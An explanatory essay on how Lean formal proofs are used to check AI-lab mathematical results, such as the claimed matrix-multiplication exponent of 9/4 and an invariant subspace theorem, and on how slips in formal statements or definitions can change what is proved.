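The textbook method for multiplying two $n\times n$ matrices takes about $n^3$ operations. In 1969 Volker Strassen found a method that needs only about $n^{2.81}$, and by 2024 researchers had lowered the exponent to about 2.371. The *matrix multiplication exponent* ω is the lowest exponent that any method can reach or come arbitrarily close to. It is at least 2, because the result alone contains $n^2$ numbers. Many researchers expected it to be exactly 2.

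The exponent of matrix multiplication, ω, is 9/4, so doubling the size of the matrices multiplies the work of the best methods by about $2^{9/4}\approx4.8$, compared with 8 for the textbook method. Maier (2026) describes the two halves of the result in *Matrix Multiplication Has an Exponent of 9/4, OpenAI Claims, and Not 2*. In October OpenAI released a proof that ω is at most 9/4 over the complex numbers, and other researchers soon extended it to every *field* (a number system with the four usual operations). In November OpenAI added a 111-page proof that no method can have a lower exponent.

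The second half is a proof by contradiction. A faster way of multiplying matrices could repeatedly shrink networks that test whether a list contains duplicates, until the networks were smaller than another theorem allows.

Lean needs an exact definition of a "method". Maier read the formal statement, which concerns programs that start from the matrix entries and constants and then add, subtract and multiply. Each operation costs one unit, and the outputs must equal the entries of the product exactly. If $C(n)$ is the lowest cost for $n\times n$ matrices, the exponent is

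$$\omega=\inf\{\tau : C(n)=O(n^{\tau})\}$$

and the formal theorem is that ω = 9/4 over every field. Go Check Yourself's *GCY's audit of OpenAI's ω = 9/4 & element distinctness circuit bridge* (2026) reports that the proof passed two separate kernels. It has 257,771 lines, not counting Lean's standard mathematical library, Mathlib.

As with Enflo's paper, the result refutes a human mathematician's earlier claim. Kasanmascheff's *OpenAI Claims to Have Found the Fundamental Speed Limit of Matrix Multiplication* mentions a September preprint by Zhi-Wei Sun that put the exponent at 2 over every field.

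### A theorem that differs from the paper

OpenAI's formal theorem is narrower than the one in its paper because it covers only programs that don't divide, while the paper also allows methods that do. This difference affects the lower bound, since a method that uses division might conceivably be faster. It doesn't affect the upper bound, since a fast method without division still works when division is allowed.

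For infinite fields, such as the real or complex numbers, Strassen closed this gap in 1973 by proving that division never lowers the exponent. The paper also gives a minimum number of multiplications or divisions for each matrix size, $n^{9/4}/2$ rounded up, but OpenAI has not formalized this minimum.

Kasanmascheff writes that the formal result does cover division. Maier's account is more detailed and names the operations that the formal statement allows, so it is probably more reliable. Settling the disagreement requires reading the formal statement. Running the proof through another kernel would not settle it, because both writers could accept the proof and still disagree about what it proves.

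Anthropic lists two differences between its invariant subspace paper and the Lean version. A final estimate in the Lean version has an extra factor of two, and the Lean proof obtains the operator as a strong limit, whereas the paper uses a norm limit. A strong limit requires the error to shrink to zero for each vector separately, while a norm limit requires the largest error over all vectors of length 1 to shrink to zero.

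A sequence of operators can converge on each list without converging uniformly. For example, take the operator that keeps the first $n$ entries of a list and replaces the rest with zeros. For any one list in ℓ², the result approaches the original as $n$ grows. But for every $n$, the operator turns the list whose only nonzero entry is a 1 in place $n+1$ into all zeros, so the largest error among lists of norm 1 never falls below 1.

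These differences concern how the operator is built. The famous question was whether a bounded operator without a closed invariant subspace exists, and the formal theorem still establishes that one does.

### How a small slip can change the question

A missing word could have done more damage. Suppose somebody left out "closed" when writing the problem in Lean. Take any vector $x$ other than 0 and form all finite combinations of

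$$x,\;Tx,\;T^2x,\;T^3x,\dots$$

The operator maps this set into itself, and the set is not {0}. It also can't be the whole of an infinite-dimensional Hilbert space, because finite combinations of a sequence of vectors never fill one. So every operator would have an invariant subspace, and the answer would change from no to an easy yes. As a test, Go Check Yourself removed the word from Anthropic's theorem. Lean then rejected the proof, and the site proved the opposite statement.

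Another trap is leaving out a condition that excludes trivial counterexamples. Google DeepMind's *Invariant Subspace Problem*, a page in a library of conjectures written in Lean, avoids this by requiring the space to have at least two dimensions. A one-dimensional space has no subspaces except {0} and itself, so without that condition anyone could refute the formal statement in one line.

A formal theorem can also be true because nothing satisfies its definitions. One consequence of OpenAI's work is that any circuit that tests a list for duplicates must have more than a certain number of gates. This theorem would hold trivially if the formal definition accidentally ruled out every such circuit. Go Check Yourself therefore constructed a working circuit in Lean for every list size from 1 upwards. The site's own definition allows no circuits for size 0, but this is harmless because the theorem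 concerns only large sizes.

Authors can make such slips less likely by connecting a new definition to a familiar one. *A Structural Proof of the Lower Bound 21 for $3\times3$ Matrix Multiplication* (2026) includes a Lean proof that its technical definition agrees with ordinary multiplication for every pair of matrices. Anthropic used a program to confirm that its statement of Fermat's Last Theorem matched the one already in Mathlib. Readers can then rely on the people who wrote the earlier statement, who had no stake in the new proof.

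People may have little to check even when a proof is enormous, because they have to understand only the statement and the definitions it uses. The Lean proof of the Riemann hypothesis, released in November 2026, has about 175,000 files, according to IBTimes Australia's *Anthropic Mathematician Claims Claude Helped Prove Riemann Hypothesis*. Experts still had to confirm that the code stated the problem correctly. In *Claude and Levent Alpöge Prove the Riemann Hypothesis*, thezvi reports that the Lean and Mathlib communities have since verified the proof.

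Without a formal proof, people have to check the argument as well. OpenAI's October release contained 722 manuscripts, and the company withdrew three of them after somebody found a sign error. thezvi (2026) notes in *New Math from OpenAI* that the three came from a group without Lean proofs. Three cases are too few to compare error rates, but a sign error in a proof step is the sort of error a kernel catches.

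### Questions without a formal statement

Some engineering problems allow the same kind of test. Reservoir's *SP1 Lean* describes Lean proofs that part of a virtual machine follows the specification of RISC-V, a standard set of processor instructions. The specification plays the role of the rules of chess. If the specification omits something users care about, such as speed, the proof does not cover it.

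Even in mathematics, a machine can check a proof only after somebody has written the statement in a formal language such as Lean. *Formalization of Erdős problems* reports more than 1,100 problems on a website of questions posed by the mathematician Paul Erdős. In late 2025, only about 240 of them had a statement in Lean.

A long-range forecast is easier to state than to check. "Women will hold over half of the seats in the US Senate in 2035" is precise enough, but neither it nor its opposite follows from any axioms. Nobody can prove it or look up the answer until the seats can be counted in 2035.

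Policy advice is harder still to check. Suppose an AI system recommends that a city build a new airport. An economist could write a model of the city in Lean and prove that, in the model, the airport pays for itself within twenty years. The proof would rule out errors in the reasoning. But opponents would probably dispute the assumed passenger numbers, or object that the model puts no price on noise, and Lean can't settle either point. Waiting twenty years wouldn't fully settle them either, because nobody would see how the city would have fared without the airport. A tester could still ask the AI system related questions and look for contradictions, such as a higher passenger forecast when the same ticket costs more.
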